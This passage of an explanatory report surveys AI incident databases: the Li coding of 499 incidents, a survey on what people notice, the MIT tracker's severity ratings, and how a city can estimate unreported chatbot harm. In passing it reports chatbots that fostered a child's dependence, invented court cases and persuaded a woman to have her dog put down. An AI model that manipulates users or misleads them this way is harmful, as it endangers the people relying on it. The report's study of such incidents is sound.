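An investigator would need months of complete conversations to recover the output, because each side in a lawsuit quotes the messages that help its case, and dependence may build up over hundreds of messages that look harmless one at a time. The investigator would also need to examine safeguards, including age checks, the app's response to any mention of self-harm, and limits on how long a child can use it.

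Nobody can say with confidence whether a safer chatbot would have prevented this death, because suicide usually has several causes. The MIT and OpenAI trial of chatbot use can't show what caused an individual death. But a provider doesn't have to wait for proof of cause before protecting other children. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, a change that would be sensible even if a jury had cleared the company.

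### What 499 incidents have in common

A single case can show how harm came about, but finding patterns requires many cases. Li and colleagues took their 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which both collect public reports and have people review them. For each incident, two researchers recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms and every failure that had directly contributed. They practised together on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and resolved every disagreement through discussion.

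Their list has 41 kinds of harm and 14 kinds of failure. Because one incident can involve several failures, the counts add up to more than 499:

| Where the failure arose | Count | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56); output that does not suit the setting (36) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
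| Release | 9 | Use that the developer did not anticipate (6) |

"Undisclosed or unwelcome use" covers cases such as students submitting AI-written essays, or a publisher using AI art where readers expected a human artist.

Hallucination was the most common source of harm to people who used the systems, while people who had not used them were mostly harmed by what someone else chose to do with AI. Harms to autonomy, such as impersonation, were the most common category, and in all but one case they affected someone other than the user. Damage to reputation was the only category that mostly affected users, developers or deployers. Li and colleagues conclude that testing a model's capabilities mainly protects its users, and that protecting others also requires studying how people use it.

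Earlier researchers analysed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found the opposite, that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to fake someone else's picture or voice. That is plausible, but the earlier team used a language model to classify its cases, which may explain some of the difference.

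Some incidents happen only when two things fail. For example, a chatbot invents court cases, and a lawyer submits them without checking that they exist. Either accurate output or a proper check would have prevented the harm, so an investigator who records only one cause would miss one of the two possible fixes.

The counts include some harms that may not have happened, because the researchers assumed the worst case when a report did not say whether anyone had been harmed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong.

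### What people notice and what they miss

Incident databases and complaints forms both depend on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, April 2026) reports a survey of what people notice. Its 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso are based on real incidents and illustrate 12 kinds of failure. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for recipes. Eight experts checked which failure each scenario illustrated, and 960 Americans then took the survey online.

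Participants were widely aware of failures visible in an output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of failures that begin with a developer's design and release choices, such as how it collects training data. Many thought that users and the public, as well as governments and companies, should help deal with the risks.

For the city, this means complaints will be better at revealing faulty answers than their causes. A tenant may report a wrong date, but she won't report that nobody was responsible for the leaflet or that the supplier skipped a test in her language. The city should therefore ask tenants what happened to them and leave the investigator to find the cause. The survey probably overstates what tenants would notice, because a written scenario draws attention to a problem that people may overlook in a real conversation. Its participants were also recruited online, so it provides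 little evidence about people who rarely use the internet.

### The MIT incident tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, because the database is growing and researchers can't read every report closely. The tracker's current total is 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The model rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories come from a classification by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and include physical harm, property damage, financial loss and violations of human rights. The researchers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*.

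One incident can appear in several categories, so adding up the categories would count some incidents more than once. The "Negligible" level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an assessor counting the incidents that caused financial loss should leave it out.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, the proportion of reported incidents involving fraud, scams or targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the proportion that someone caused on purpose. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reports. The proportion that the tracker attributes to an AI system's lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period. That proportion could have fallen just because other kinds of report increased, so the decline doesn't prove that AI systems became more reliable.

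The severity ratings are less certain than they appear in the charts. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched the experts' final, agreed ratings at least as well as the experts had first matched each other, but that initial agreement was low, and ten incidents are too few to establish how reliably the models rate severity. The city should have two people rate the severity of each incident in its own register and keep both ratings if they differ.

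### What incident records can't show

The largest gap is harm that nobody reports, but the city can estimate it for its own service. Suppose it searches its logs and finds 50 conversations in which the chatbot gave the old deadline, but only five of those tenants complained. That is about one complaint for every ten wrong answers. If the city also has 12 complaints about wrong advice on repairs, the true number of wrong answers about repairs could be nearer 120. This assumes that people are equally likely to complain about both, which is doubtful, so the city should check the repair answers too. Nobody can make this calculation from a public database, because it has no record of the conversations that went unreported.

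Diffuse harm is missing from these databases for a different reason. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and the MIT tracker rates incidents one at a time. If 5,000 tenants never hear about a rebate, a journalist has no event to describe. The same applies when people gradually lose a skill because they rely on AI, or when an occupation slowly disappears.

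The records also depend on what journalists and editors look for. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026) warns that some clusters among them, such as a group of reports from Kosovo, come from editors' systematic searches. A reader could easily mistake that cluster for a sudden crisis in Kosovo. In another roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) notes that many scams rely on someone or something familiar to local people, so English-language news alone would give a poor picture of them.

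Totals depend heavily on what counts as an incident. The OECD (2025) runs a monitor that collects news automatically and uses a broader definition that includes hazards. It lists about 17,000 entries, more than ten times as many as the MIT tracker. Many databases also mix very different technologies. Simon Mylius, a researcher on the MIT project, told TIME that combining self-driving cars and chatbots without a clear structure makes trends very difficult to see.

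Even a complete list of incidents would not show how risky AI is, because it would not show how often people use it without harm. The OECD notes that media attention to AI incidents seems to be growing but that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can fall without any change in the rate of harm, for example if journalists write more about AI companies' profits. Similarly, Li and colleagues' 198 cases of malicious use and 56 of hallucination don't show that a given use of AI is more likely to be malicious than to produce a false statement, because most false statements never reach a newspaper.

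The city can avoid this problem because it knows how many conversations its chatbot has. Suppose it confirms 12 cases of harm in the first year, from 20,000 conversations, and 30 in the second, from 100,000. The number of people harmed more than doubles, while the rate halves from 0.06% to 0.03%. The city should publish both figures, because the rate shows whether the chatbot is getting safer and the number shows how many people need help.
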